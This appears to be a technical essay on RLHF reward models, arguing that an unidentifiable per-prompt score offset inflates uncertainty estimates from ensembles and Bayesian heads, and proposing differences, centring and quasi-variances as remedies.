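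The usual reply is that a good critic absorbs the offset. The theorem assumes a fixed critic, but PPO keeps training the critic on the reward model's scores. Once the critic's predictions have shifted by s(x), the offset no longer changes the advantages. The critic can also start with much of the offset built in. InstructGPT's critic was initialised from the reward model, so two reward models with different offsets would have produced different initial critics, whereas the theorem assumes the same critic for both. *Direct Preference Optimization* says that a learned value function can account for a term that depends only on the prompt, but can be difficult to optimise.

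The disagreement is therefore about how quickly and accurately the critic learns s(x), including on prompts it was not trained on. A constant shift is easy to learn, but an offset that varies irregularly between prompts is harder, and the critic has to learn it while the language model's average score is changing.

Experiments haven't settled how much this matters. Wu and colleagues propose an alternative to PPO called P3O, which generates two answers to each prompt and uses only the difference between their scores. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue, with language models of up to 6 billion parameters. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57 per cent of the time. But P3O also has no critic and makes its updates per answer instead of per token, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the offset. The P3O model in that comparison had also moved further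 from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 9.8 against 7.0 for PPO. A more direct test would run PPO twice with the same reward model, adding an artificial offset for each prompt in one of the runs.

### How developers have set the offset

Early RLHF projects set the offset with a single number for all prompts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) normalised the reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over prompts and the initial language model's answers. InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores so that labeller-written answers averaged zero. Neither shift removes differences in offset between prompts.

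Other projects used a separate baseline for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* describes earlier work that normalised rewards using a human-written answer to the prompt as the baseline. Subtracting that answer's score cancels the offset completely, but requires a human answer for every training prompt.

More recent published methods often estimate the baseline from the language model's own answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the average score of the current language model's answers to the same prompt. It presents a setting in TRL, an open-source training library, as an implementation of this idea, but that setting, much like the penalty in *Helping or Herding?*, penalizes non-zero average rewards while the reward model is being trained. This discourages large offsets but doesn't guarantee that they disappear on new prompts, whereas subtracting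 the average for each prompt removes them during reinforcement learning.

*BiasReducer* (2026), a study of how to correct biases in reward models, used GRPO to train two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It compared an original reward head with an edited one, keeping the prompts, KL penalty and training schedule the same. Any change the edit made to the offset couldn't have affected the comparison, because GRPO cancels it. PPO also remains in use, and *RewardUQ* lists both methods as standard choices. These sources are research papers and a guide, so they are weak evidence of what large laboratories do with their commercial models.

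An offset that cancels in the reward can still affect an uncertainty estimate. If a developer uses an ensemble's average score as the reward, the models' average offset is the same for every answer to a prompt, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. If the developer also subtracts a penalty for disagreement between the models, differences in their offsets can add to that disagreement or hide it. This effect can vary between answers to the same prompt, in which case GRPO doesn't remove it.

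## What goes wrong when uncertainty is attached to a single score?

An error bar on a single score mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the offset. More preference data can reduce only the uncertainty about the answer. Xu and colleagues argue on their conference poster that because the best-fitting score function isn't unique, it is hard to choose a prior, which makes uncertainty quantification ill-posed.

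The argument applies to ensembles and Bayesian methods. Xu and colleagues note that one can't tell from the variance of an ensemble's scores whether the models disagree about an answer's quality or only have different offsets.

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over score functions, and updates it as labels arrive. If the prior treats the offset as independent of the reward differences, the labels don't change the offset's distribution. Suppose two developers give the offset prior standard deviations of 1 and 10. Their error bars on every score will never fall below 1 and 10, respectively, even though they have the same data and predict the same preferences. More labels of the same kind don't reduce this uncertainty, so it isn't epistemic in the usual sense, and it isn't randomness in the labels either.

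### Three models that agree

Suppose three reward models, trained on the same pairs, score answers A and B to one prompt and answers C and D to another.

| | A | B | A − B | C | D | C − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Model 3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The scores of A and B each have a standard deviation of 3, but every model scores A exactly 1 above B and predicts that 73 per cent of annotators would choose A. The scores of C and D each have a standard deviation of only 1, but the models predict that 88, 12 and 50 per cent of annotators would choose C. A developer who used the standard deviations of single scores to decide which pair to send to a stronger judge would send A and B, even though the models disagree only about C and D.

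The formula for the variance of a difference shows what the error bars leave out:

Var(r1 − r2) = Var(r1) + Var(r2) − 2 Cov(r1, r2).

For A and B, the variance of the difference is 9 + 9 − 18 = 0. For C and D, the covariance is −1, so the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Separate error bars give the two variances but not the covariance, which reflects any shared offset. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 survey of the statistics of the field, describes methods that put confidence intervals on reward differences, but notes that RLHF often requires uncertainty estimates for the reward itself.

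### Ten reward models on RewardBench

Real ensembles can resemble models that agree on A and B. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models independently on the same data with the same settings, then scored the pairs in RewardBench. For each pair, they calculated the variance across models of the preferred answer's score and of the difference between the two answers' scores. If the models differed only in their offsets, the variance of the difference would be zero. The table gives both variances, averaged over each RewardBench category.

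| Category | Variance of the score | Variance of the difference | Estimated share of score variance common to both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 72% |
| Chat-hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 92% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 86% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 99% |

The estimates in the last column assume that the rejected answer's score varies as much as the preferred answer's. If the errors on the two answers were also unrelated, the score difference would have twice the variance of a single score. For reasoning, that would be about 9.4, but the measured variance is 0.09.

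Most, but not all, of the spread in these scores is therefore common to both answers. For chat, the difference between the two answers' scores has a standard deviation of about 1.5, on scores that run from 1 to 20, so the models also disagree about which answer is better, or by how much.

These averages can't show whether the common part varies from prompt to prompt or is mostly a constant that each model adds to all its scores. A constant would be easier to remove. The low variance for reasoning also doesn't show that the models are right about those pairs. Ten models that could barely tell two answers apart would all give differences near zero, so they would appear to agree too.

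### Preference bounds from two error bars

*RewardUQ* sets out a common way to turn error bars on scores into bounds on a preference. Each score r gets an interval from r − c·u to r + c·u, where u is the standard deviation across the ensemble and c is a multiplier. The bounds on the probability of preferring the first answer are

upper bound = σ((r1 + c·u1) − (r2 − c·u2)),

lower bound = σ((r1 − c·u1) − (r2 + c·u2)).

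With a multiplier of 2, the interval for A runs from −5 to 7 and the interval for B from −6 to 6. The probability that A is preferred to B then has a lower bound of σ(−11), or about 0.00002, and an upper bound of σ(13), or 0.999998, although all three models predict 0.73.

The upper bound on how much response A outscores response B combines the highest plausible score for A with the lowest plausible score for B. But most of the range in each score comes from the same offset, which can't be high for A and low for B at the same time. Adding the two error bars counts the offset's uncertainty twice, even though the offset cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

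For C and D, the method gives bounds of 0.02 and 0.98, which match two standard deviations of the reward difference. Adding the error bars gives the right width only when the two errors are exactly opposite, as they are here. The bounds are somewhat too wide if the errors are unrelated, and can be far too wide if they are shared.

A smaller offset also distorts uncertainty estimates. Suppose an ensemble's average scores for two answers are 2.0 and 0.5, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The predicted preference probability is 0.82, and two standard deviations of the reward difference give a range of 0.72 to 0.89. If the offset also varies between models with a standard deviation of 1.3, roughly the figure calculated earlier for randomly initialised heads, then moving each score two of its own standard deviations in opposite directions gives a range of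 0.02 to 0.999.

*RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident only if the intervals for the two scores don't overlap. The intervals for A and B overlap almost completely, so the ensemble's unanimous prediction would count as unconfident. The study's calibration measure for bounds wouldn't reveal this problem. It penalises a lower bound only for being above the observed frequency and an upper bound only for being below it, so bounds of 0 and 1 would get a perfect score.

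*RewardUQ* warns that uncentred ensembles can have "unintended large standard deviations", and its own ensembles include a centring term in the loss.

### Taking the lowest score

Lowering the reward for answers whose reward estimates are uncertain can help a lot when the uncertainty estimates are accurate. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice between three options in which the worst option had the highest but least reliable estimated reward. A policy that ignored the uncertainty had a 39 per cent chance of doing worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15 per cent for one that took it into account. However, the simulation drew the error for each option separately, so the options had no shared offset.

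*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested several ways of combining an ensemble's scores, including using the lowest score as the reward. The reasoning is that the language model then won't get a high reward for a bad answer unless every reward model overrates it.

Differences in offset can defeat this protection. Suppose Model 3 overrates B and gives it −1 instead of −3. The scores for A are still 1, 4 and −2, and those for B are now 0, 3 and −1. The lowest score is −2 for A and −1 for B, so the rule picks B, the overrated answer. If the developer first subtracts each model's offset (0, 3 and −3), the scores become 1, 1 and 1 for A and 0, 0 and 2 for B. The lowest scores are then 1 for A and 0 for B, so the rule picks A.

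If one model's offset is far enough below the others, that model gives the lowest score to every answer to the prompt, so it alone determines every comparison based on the minimum. The developer trains a whole ensemble, but the ranking comes from one model, which may not be the best. The median has a similar weakness, because the model with the middle offset can determine every comparison. *Helping or Herding?* made this point about ensembles in 2023, two years before Xu and colleagues, and called the minimum and median "meaningless" when models choose different offsets.

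Coste and colleagues' results suggest that the problem isn't always so severe. Their ensembles usually had five reward models. Each had its own random seed, which changed the starting weights of the reward head, so the offsets could differ from the start. They used best-of-n sampling and measured the quality of the chosen answers with a much larger reward model. All three ensemble rules, including taking the minimum score, beat the average result from a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent when a quarter of the labels were wrong. If one model had determined every comparison for each prompt, taking the minimum should have done only about as well as using a single model. The offsets were therefore probably small enough for more than one model to influence the comparisons.

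*Helping or Herding?* centred its scores but still found that taking the minimum worked worse than the other rules it tried, so offsets aren't the only possible reason for a poor result.

### Subtracting a standard deviation

Another approach subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average score. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with an ensemble of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a shared, frozen network. Xu and colleagues criticise this method, among others.

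Suppose a prompt has a safe answer and a risky answer. Apart from the offset, the models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the safe answer and 1 for the risky one. If the models also have independent offsets with a standard deviation of 3, the totals are

safe: √(3² + 0.5²) = 3.04,

risky: √(3² + 1²) = 3.16.

The gap between the penalties has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, which can change the choice of answer. Suppose the average scores are 1.0 for the safe answer and 1.3 for the risky one, and the multiplier is 1. Without the offset, the penalised scores are 0.5 and 0.3, so the safe answer is chosen. With the offset, they are −2.04 and −1.86, so the risky answer is chosen.

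A multiplier of about 4 would restore the original gap for this prompt. But on a prompt where the models' offsets agree, the same multiplier would make the gap 2.0, four times as large as intended. The strength of the penalty would depend on how much the offsets vary, which is unrelated to the quality of the answers.

Zhai and colleagues subtract the average standard deviation of all answers seen so far from each new answer's standard deviation. This moves the penalties closer to zero but doesn't restore the gap between two answers to the same prompt. They also add a loss term that encourages the adapters' weights to differ, because ordinary LoRA ensembles give very similar outputs. Some of this extra diversity may appear as differences in offset, which the preference loss doesn't penalize.

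Zhai and colleagues tested the ensemble's uncertainty estimates with expected calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. They calculated the probabilities from score differences, so the offset cancelled. The test therefore can't detect offsets that inflate the standard deviation used in the penalty, although it can show whether the ensemble predicts preferences well.

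### Subtracting a variance

Subtracting a multiple of the variance avoids part of this problem. The offset adds 9 to the variance of every answer to the prompt, raising it from 0.25 to 9.25 for the safe answer and from 1 to 10 for the risky one. The gap between them is still 0.75, so the extra penalty cancels in best-of-n sampling and GRPO, just as an ordinary offset does.

This works only if the offset isn't correlated with the errors on individual answers. In general, the variance of a score is

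s² + v² + 2ρsv,

where s is the standard deviation of the offset, v is the standard deviation of the answer's own error, and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.3 for the safe answer and 0 for the risky one, the safe answer's variance rises by 0.9 to 10.15. It then gets a larger penalty than the risky answer.

In a small ensemble, chance alone can produce such correlations. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a five-model estimate of the gap between the two variances has a standard deviation of about 0.7 without the offset and about 3.4 with it. The true gap is only 0.75. It would take roughly 80 models to bring the noise from the offset down to about the size of this gap. A variance penalty therefore keeps the right gap on average, but an ensemble of five estimates it poorly when the offsets vary widely.

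Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) compared the two penalties in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, using a reward model with 70 million parameters. They used a Laplace approximation, which represents the plausible weights as a normal distribution around the trained ones. The two penalties gave similar results in best-of-n sampling, though the variance penalty perhaps did slightly better when n was small. The cancellation of the offset could explain that advantage, but so could other differences, such as squaring, which makes the penalty heavier for very uncertain answers and lighter for the rest.

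### The Bayesian linear head

Bayesian methods can calculate an error bar without training an ensemble. In the Bayesian linear head that *RewardUQ* tests, the score is a weighted sum of features z from a frozen language model. Each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ, where λ is the ridge coefficient, so a small λ means a wide prior.

After training, the method builds the matrix

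H = Σ (z_chosen − z_rejected)(z_chosen − z_rejected)ᵀ + λI,

where the sum covers all the training pairs and I is the identity matrix. The full Laplace approximation gives more weight to pairs with similar scores, but *RewardUQ* leaves these weights out to save computation. The larger H is in some direction, the more the data have narrowed the plausible weights in that direction. The standard deviation of a score is √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

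Suppose the features split cleanly into a part z0 that depends only on the prompt and a part z1 that varies with the answer. Both answers to a prompt have the same z0, so its difference is always zero and the sum in H contributes nothing in those directions. Only the ridge term λ remains, so the variance of the score is

|z0|²/λ + (the variance from z1).

The first term is the prior variance of the prompt-only part, and it stays the same however many labels arrive. If z0 has length 1 and λ is 0.01, the first term is 100, which is a standard deviation of 10. If z1 is a single feature with a value of 1 that differs by 1 between the answers in each pair, 62,000 pairs reduce the standard deviation it contributes to about 0.004, but the total standard deviation is still 10.

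With these numbers, the error bar barely depends on the answer. If the standard deviations from z1 are 0.5 for one answer and 1 for another, the total standard deviations are 10.01 and 10.05. A prompt with a z0 of length 2 gives every answer an error bar of about 20, even if the training data contain thousands of similar prompts. The same H gives a sensible variance for a reward difference, because z0 cancels before the variance is calculated. However, the preference bounds use the error bars on single scores.

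This is an idealised case. A real language model's features mix information about the prompt and the answer, so even a feature that mostly reflects the prompt will usually differ slightly between two answers. Suppose such a feature has a value of 1 and differs by 0.01 in every pair. Over 62,000 pairs, these small differences add 6.2 to H, and the standard deviation falls from 10 to about 0.4. The Bayesian head also did well on *RewardUQ*'s benchmarks, so such extreme error bars are probably uncommon in practice.

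The smaller error bar, however, relies on the strong assumption that reward is linear in the feature. The labels show how preferences change when the feature moves by 0.01, but the model applies the same weight to the feature's full value of 1. If the relationship isn't linear over that range, the error bar of 0.4 is too small.

The same reasoning applies to Yang and colleagues' method, which puts a distribution on LoRA weights instead of the head alone. If a change to the weights shifts the two scores in each training pair by the same amount, the labels don't constrain it, so it keeps its prior variance.

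### Error bars from raw embeddings

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a similar formula but a different matrix. Theirs is the other method that Xu and colleagues criticise. It takes the embedding e of each answer, the vector from the network's last layer, and builds

M = λI + Σ e·eᵀ,

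where the sum covers both answers in every training pair. The uncertainty of a score is b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where b is a constant that depends on the dataset. An answer with an embedding unlike those in the training data gets a large error bar.

Preference labels contain no information about the weight of a feature that depends only on the prompt. But M is computed from embeddings instead of the differences between them, so such features get a low uncertainty. If a feature has a value of 1 for every answer, 62,000 pairs add 124,000 to M in that feature's direction, and the uncertainty falls to about 0.003 times b. The Bayesian head would give an uncertainty of 10.

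Zhang and colleagues prove, for infinitely wide networks, that their uncertainty estimate plus a constant bounds the error in the score with high probability. But preference data have the same distribution whether the true scores are r or r + 100, and no interval narrower than 100 can contain both. The bound therefore needs an assumption about the true scores in addition to the data, such as a limit on the size of the weights.

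Using raw embeddings can also understate the uncertainty of a reward difference. Suppose half of 62,000 training pairs are in English and half are in French, with both answers in a pair always in the same language. One feature is 1 for French and 0 for English. The labels never show whether people prefer French or English, but the French answers add 62,000 to M, so the uncertainty from this feature is only about 0.004 times b. If the language model writes one answer in each language, the reward difference depends on a weight that the labels didn't constrain. With λ at 0.01, the Bayesian head would give this difference a standard deviation of at least 10.

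In a synthetic test with known rewards, Zhang and colleagues found that their uncertainty measure tracked the gap between true and estimated rewards. An unfamiliar embedding can therefore be a useful warning even if the measure isn't a valid error bar. Their training method also compares the language model's answers with reference answers to the same prompts, so any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the penalty.

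### Models that predict a variance

Some reward models output a mean and a variance for each answer, usually to represent disagreement between people. This variance is aleatoric, but preference pairs don't identify it either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a model needs more than pairwise preferences, and proposes adding two coarse labels for individual answers.

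Suppose each annotator's rewards for two answers are independent draws from normal distributions, and the annotator chooses the answer with the higher reward. The probability of choosing the first answer is

Φ((m1 − m2) / √(v1 + v2)),

where m1 and m2 are the means, v1 and v2 are the variances, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Adding the same offset to both means changes nothing, as before. Multiplying both means by 10 and both variances by 100 also changes nothing, because the top and bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold.

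With means of 2.0 and 0.5 and variances of 1 and 1.25, the difference in means divided by the square root of the summed variances is 1.5/1.5, so the preference probability is Φ(1), or about 0.84. Means of 20 and 5 with variances of 100 and 125 give the same probability. A model that learns the noise therefore lacks the fixed scale of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and the size of its predicted variance is arbitrary unless something other than the preference labels fixes the unit.

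## Can a pointwise model still give sound uncertainty estimates?

A pointwise model can give a usable error bar on the difference between two answers' scores, because the offset cancels. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt are not enough for an error bar on a single score, which also needs a stated prior or convention, an assumption about the form of the reward, or extra labels.

### A prior for the offset

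Xu and colleagues call uncertainty for pointwise models ill-posed because preference data don't single out one score function. A Bayesian can reply that the data don't have to, because with a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to one), Bayes' rule produces a posterior even if no amount of data could identify the parameters.

Write d for the reward differences and s for the offset. The probability of the labels depends only on d, so

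p(d, s | labels) = p(d | labels) · p(s | d).

The factor p(d | labels) is an ordinary posterior, which narrows with more labels. The factor p(s | d) comes from the prior, so labels can change the distribution of s only if the prior links s to d, and then only by changing the distribution of d.

The term "ill-posed" is literally correct when the prior on the offset is improper. If all offsets from minus infinity to infinity are equally likely under the prior, they remain equally likely under the posterior, so a single score has no mean or standard deviation. The difference between two scores still has a proper posterior, as long as its own prior is proper.

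Some ordinary priors contain a strong assumption about the offset. Suppose the scores of all answers to a prompt have independent normal priors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Unlimited comparisons between two answers determine the difference between their scores but not the average, which has a prior standard deviation of 0.71. The error bar on each score therefore falls from 1 to 0.71 and no further. With ten answers it falls to 0.32, and with a hundred to 0.1. The labels contain no information about the offset. The error bars shrink because the prior assumes that the average score for every prompt is close to zero, and closer the more answers there are.

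There is a good case for independent normal priors in the classical Bradley-Terry problem. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026), which develops a method for ranking items such as pupils' essays, cites an analysis that set four requirements for a prior. It should be proper, and it should stay the same if someone relabels the items, swaps wins with losses or removes an item. Independent normal priors meet all four, while some common alternatives fail at least one. But the assumption that answers average zero matters much more in a preference dataset, which has a separate offset for each prompt and often only two answers to average over. A set of essays has a single offset, and ranking them doesn't require it.

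The Bayesian reply shows that a posterior does exist, but Xu and colleagues are still right that the choice of prior matters in practice, because more labels don't reduce the influence of the prior for s. Anyone who reports an error bar on a single score should therefore state the prior for the offset. An ensemble may not have such a prior, because the spread of its offsets comes from random starting weights and side effects of training.

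### Subtract first, then measure the spread

For an ensemble, the remedy is to change the order of two steps. Each model k gives a reward difference

d_k = r_k(x, y1) − r_k(x, y2),

and the uncertainty is the standard deviation of these differences across the models. Each model's offset cancels before anyone measures the spread. The calculation needs no new training and no extra runs of the network. In the earlier example of three models, it gives 0 for A and B and 2 for C and D, as it should.

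The models' predicted probabilities, σ(d_k), don't contain the offset either. Their variance is the epistemic part of the formula in *RewardUQ*, so an ensemble of pointwise models already gives a well-posed estimate of epistemic uncertainty about preferences.

The same order works for other methods. In the Bayesian linear head, the standard deviation of a difference is

√((z1 − z2)ᵀ H⁻¹ (z1 − z2)),

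where z1 and z2 are the two answers' features. *RewardUQ* also tests Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off entries in the network's last vector and treats 20 such random masks as an ensemble. Here, each difference should use the same mask for both answers, as the training loss does.

That dropout method takes its scores from DPO's implicit reward, which requires the policy's probabilities to sum to one. If two dropout masks give the same reward differences between all answers, they also give the same scores, so no free offset inflates the spread. But this way of fixing the offset can divide the uncertainty very unevenly between the answers. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, and β is 1. If one mask gives a reward difference of 1 and another gives 2, the better answer's implicit scores are 0.38 and 0.57, and the worse answer's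 are −0.62 and −1.43. The masks' reward differences differ by 1, and the worse answer's score accounts for about 0.81 of that.

Best-of-n sampling needs a score for each answer rather than each pair. A developer can subtract each model's average score over the n answers from that model's scores, then take the minimum across models or apply an uncertainty penalty as usual. This removes the offset, but each answer's uncertainty estimate then depends on the other answers in the group.

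Suppose three models agree about A and B but make errors of −3, 0 and 3 on C, and we subtract each model's group average from its scores. In a group with only A and B, both have a standard deviation of 0. Adding C moves the averages by −1, 0 and 1, so A and B now have a standard deviation of 1 and C has one of 2. C still gets the largest penalty, but its standard deviation is only 1 higher than A's, compared with 3 higher without the subtraction. In a group of 30 answers where the models disagree only about C, the difference would be 2.8.

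### From a kernel on scores to a kernel on pairs

Gaussian processes show exactly how uncertainty about scores relates to uncertainty about preferences. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions. Its kernel k gives the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs. If the scores follow a Gaussian process, so do the reward differences. The kernel for two pairs of answers, (y1, y2) to prompt x and (y1', y2') to prompt x', is

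K = k(y1, y1') − k(y1, y2') − k(y2, y1') + k(y2, y2'),

where each answer comes with its own prompt.

An independent random offset with kernel c(x, x') adds c(x, x') to all four terms. Two of the terms have a plus sign and two have a minus sign, so the additions cancel and K doesn't change. For example, if the rewards of two answers to a prompt have prior variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, the prior variance of their difference is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 1. An offset with a standard deviation of 10 raises the variances to 101 and the covariance to 100.5, but the variance of the difference is still 1.

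The offset also cancels in the covariance between a single score and any labelled difference, which is k(y, y1') − k(y, y2'). The posterior variance of a single score is therefore

c(x, x) + (the posterior variance without the offset).

Two developers can choose completely different kernels for the offset and still get identical posteriors for every reward difference.

Swapping y1 and y2 flips the sign of the difference, so a Gaussian process on scores is also a pairwise preference model, one in which p is always the difference between two scores. A developer could use K directly, without the scores, and get the same predictions and uncertainty. The Bayesian linear head is a special case whose prior corresponds to k = z · z'/λ, so K = (z1 − z2) · (z1' − z2')/λ.

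The best argument against calling pointwise uncertainty ill-posed is that a pointwise model has a sound posterior over which of two answers people prefer. The uncertainty is ambiguous only for a single score considered on its own.

### What an error bar is relative to

Statisticians faced this ambiguity long before reward models existed. Suppose judges compare each pair of three equally strong items 100 times. For any two items, the direct comparisons provide 100 × 0.25 = 25 units of information about the difference in their scores, and the comparisons with the third item add 12.5. The standard error of the difference is therefore 1/√37.5, or 0.163. The standard errors of the individual scores depend on the convention used to fix the offset.

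| Standard error | Scores sum to zero | Item 1 fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.094 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 0.094 | 0.163 |
| Item 3 | 0.094 | 0.163 |
| Difference between any two items | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Difference between items 2 and 3, ignoring covariance | 0.133 | 0.231 |

Both conventions are valid. An item's score has an uncertainty of 0.094 relative to the average of the three items and 0.163 relative to item 1. The total variance is 0.027 if the scores sum to zero and 0.053 if item 1 is fixed, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' proof that the sum-to-zero rule minimises it. But even under this rule, readers will get a misleading result if they combine two error bars as if the errors were independent, as the last row of the table shows.

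Statisticians developed quasi-variances to solve this problem. Each item gets one number, q, and the variance of the difference between two items is approximately the sum of their q's. In the example, each q is 0.0133, and √(0.0133 + 0.0133) gives the correct 0.163. With three items, the match is always exact:

q1 = (v12 + v13 − v23) / 2,

where v12 is the variance of the difference between items 1 and 2, and so on. With more items it is usually an approximation, but often a close one.

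Reward model ensembles could use the same method. In an earlier example, a safe answer had a variance of 0.25 and a risky one had a variance of 1, but an offset with a variance of 9 made their penalties nearly equal. If we add a third answer with a variance of 0.5 and the errors are independent, the variances of the differences are 1.25 for safe and risky, 0.75 for safe and third, and 1.5 for risky and third. The formula then gives quasi-variances of 0.25, 1 and 0.5, which the offset doesn't affect. Subtracting their square roots from the average scores of 1.0 for the safe answer and 1.3 for the risky one gives 0.5 and 0.3, so the safe answer again scores higher.

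If the errors are correlated, quasi-variances no longer equal the variances of the individual errors, and one of them can even be negative. With only two answers, the data determine the sum of the two quasi-variances but not how to divide it, so identifying which answer is the uncertain one requires a third answer or a further assumption.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) handles a similar offset when ranking language models by human preference. In its model, each language model's strength is an intercept plus a weighted sum of the prompt's features, such as its length. Shifting every language model's intercept and weights by the same amounts changes no prediction, so the offset can vary from prompt to prompt. The paper makes the intercepts sum to zero across language models, and does the same for each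 feature's weights, so the strengths sum to zero on every prompt.

They then build confidence intervals for the differences and derive each language model's possible ranks from those, because intervals for individual strengths generally don't give valid intervals for ranks. In one example, they rank five language models using a dataset of about 55,000 human comparisons. The intervals for the ranks widen as prompts get longer, and for long prompts the data are no longer enough to order several of the models.

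This kind of centring works because the same language models answer every prompt. A reward model has no fixed list of answers, so a developer has to centre its scores on whatever answers are available.

### The centring penalty in training

*RewardUQ* builds centring into the training of its ensembles. It adds two terms to each model's preference loss. The first keeps the models diverse by penalising the squared distance between a model's weights and their random starting values, divided by the number of weights and multiplied by a coefficient λ. The second is the penalty from *Helping or Herding?* on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, multiplied by a coefficient γ. The γ term pulls the offset towards zero, but the λ term holds it near its random starting value.

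The formula in *Helping or Herding?* adds the penalty to a log-likelihood that training maximises, which would push the sums away from zero. This is apparently a sign error, since the text describes the opposite effect.

Perfect centring would also correct *RewardUQ*'s preference bounds. If model k's reward difference is d_k, its centred scores are d_k/2 and −d_k/2. Each score then has half the standard deviation of the difference, so the two error bars add up to the error bar of the difference.

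However, centring wasn't always part of the best settings the study found. The study tried γ values of 0, 0.01 and 0.1 for an ensemble of 20 small heads on each of ten frozen base models. The best value was 0.01 for seven models and 0 for the other three, which were apparently all general-purpose Qwen3 models with no earlier training as reward models. Weight decay was also zero, so neither penalty pulled those three ensembles' offsets towards zero.

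This suggests that offsets weren't a serious problem for those three ensembles. The search favoured settings that gave many confident correct predictions, and large offsets would have reduced that number by making the intervals overlap. But the published table gives only the selected settings, so a positive γ may have done almost as well. For its ensemble of LoRA adapters, the study fixed γ at 0.01 and didn't test zero.

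The penalty can also distort the preferences if the network can't adjust the offset separately for each prompt. For example, a model might score an answer as w times its number of correct facts, and train only on pairs where one answer has 3 facts and the other has 1. If people choose the answer with more facts 82 per cent of the time, the best w is 0.75. The penalty adds γ(3w + w)² to the loss, or 0.16w² when γ is 0.01. This lowers the best w to about 0.51, so the model predicts 74 per cent instead of 82. Adding a bias of −2w to each score would bring the sum back to zero without changing the difference. But one bias can't centre every pair if the number of facts varies between prompts, so the model needs a way to represent s(x).

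Centring scores on training pairs doesn't make them comparable between prompts. Two excellent answers to one prompt would average zero, and so would two terrible answers to another. Centring also doesn't guarantee that different models will have the same offset on new prompts, or on new answers to training prompts. A developer who centres scores during training should therefore still take score differences within each model when measuring uncertainty.

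### Confidence intervals for a single score

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives a confidence interval for a single score from preference data alone. The paper's assumptions remove the offset, so this result does not contradict the proof that the offset is free.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, θ · φ(x, y), with no intercept. They also let annotators differ in reliability. Each annotator's reliability, which can be negative for someone who tends to choose the worse answer, multiplies the reward difference, so an offset would still cancel. Their algorithm alternates between updating the reward weights and updating the weights that predict reliability. They prove that the estimates become normally distributed around the true values as the data grow, and obtain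 the 95 per cent interval

θ · φ ± 1.96 · √(φᵀSφ / n),

where n is the number of comparisons and S is an estimated covariance matrix.

The important assumption is that the feature differences between compared answers vary in every direction. This rules out an intercept and features that depend only on the prompt, so the model has no free offset. The interval is valid if the reward has this form, but the preference data can't confirm that it does, because adding a term s(x) that depends only on the prompt wouldn't change the label probabilities.

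Their simulation satisfies this assumption by design. Prompts and answers are single numbers, and each of the three features is a product that includes the answer. With 200, 400 and 600 comparisons, the 95 per cent intervals for the weights contained the true values 95.8, 94.8 and 95.2 per cent of the time, and their average length fell from 2.55 to 1.26. These results support the theory when its assumptions hold, but the simulation doesn't test the case where part of the true reward depends only on the prompt.

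Liu and colleagues also give an interval for the difference between two answers' scores. They add the variances of the two scores and leave out the covariance, arguing that answers from two different language models are independent given the prompt. But the uncertainty comes from the estimated weights, which both scores share, so the correct variance is (φ1 − φ2)ᵀS(φ1 − φ2)/n.

The covariance between two scores can greatly change the standard error of their difference. Suppose the first answer has features (2, 1), the second has (2, 0), and the two weights have independent errors with variances of 0.04 and 0.01. The scores have variances of 0.17 and 0.16, so adding these and ignoring the covariance gives a standard error of 0.57 for the difference. The correct standard error is 0.1, because the first feature has the same value in both answers and cancels. With the wider interval, a developer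 would miss many real differences. If the covariance were negative, ignoring it would make the interval too narrow.

For answers that aren't independent, they suggest adding the two standard errors, which gives 0.81 here. The resulting interval is never too narrow, but in this case it is even wider. The correct formula uses the same matrix S and is no harder to compute.

### Labels that fix the offset

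Reward differences are enough to choose between answers to the same prompt. Applying one threshold to many prompts, or deciding which prompts a language model answers badly, requires knowing the offset, which extra labels can provide.

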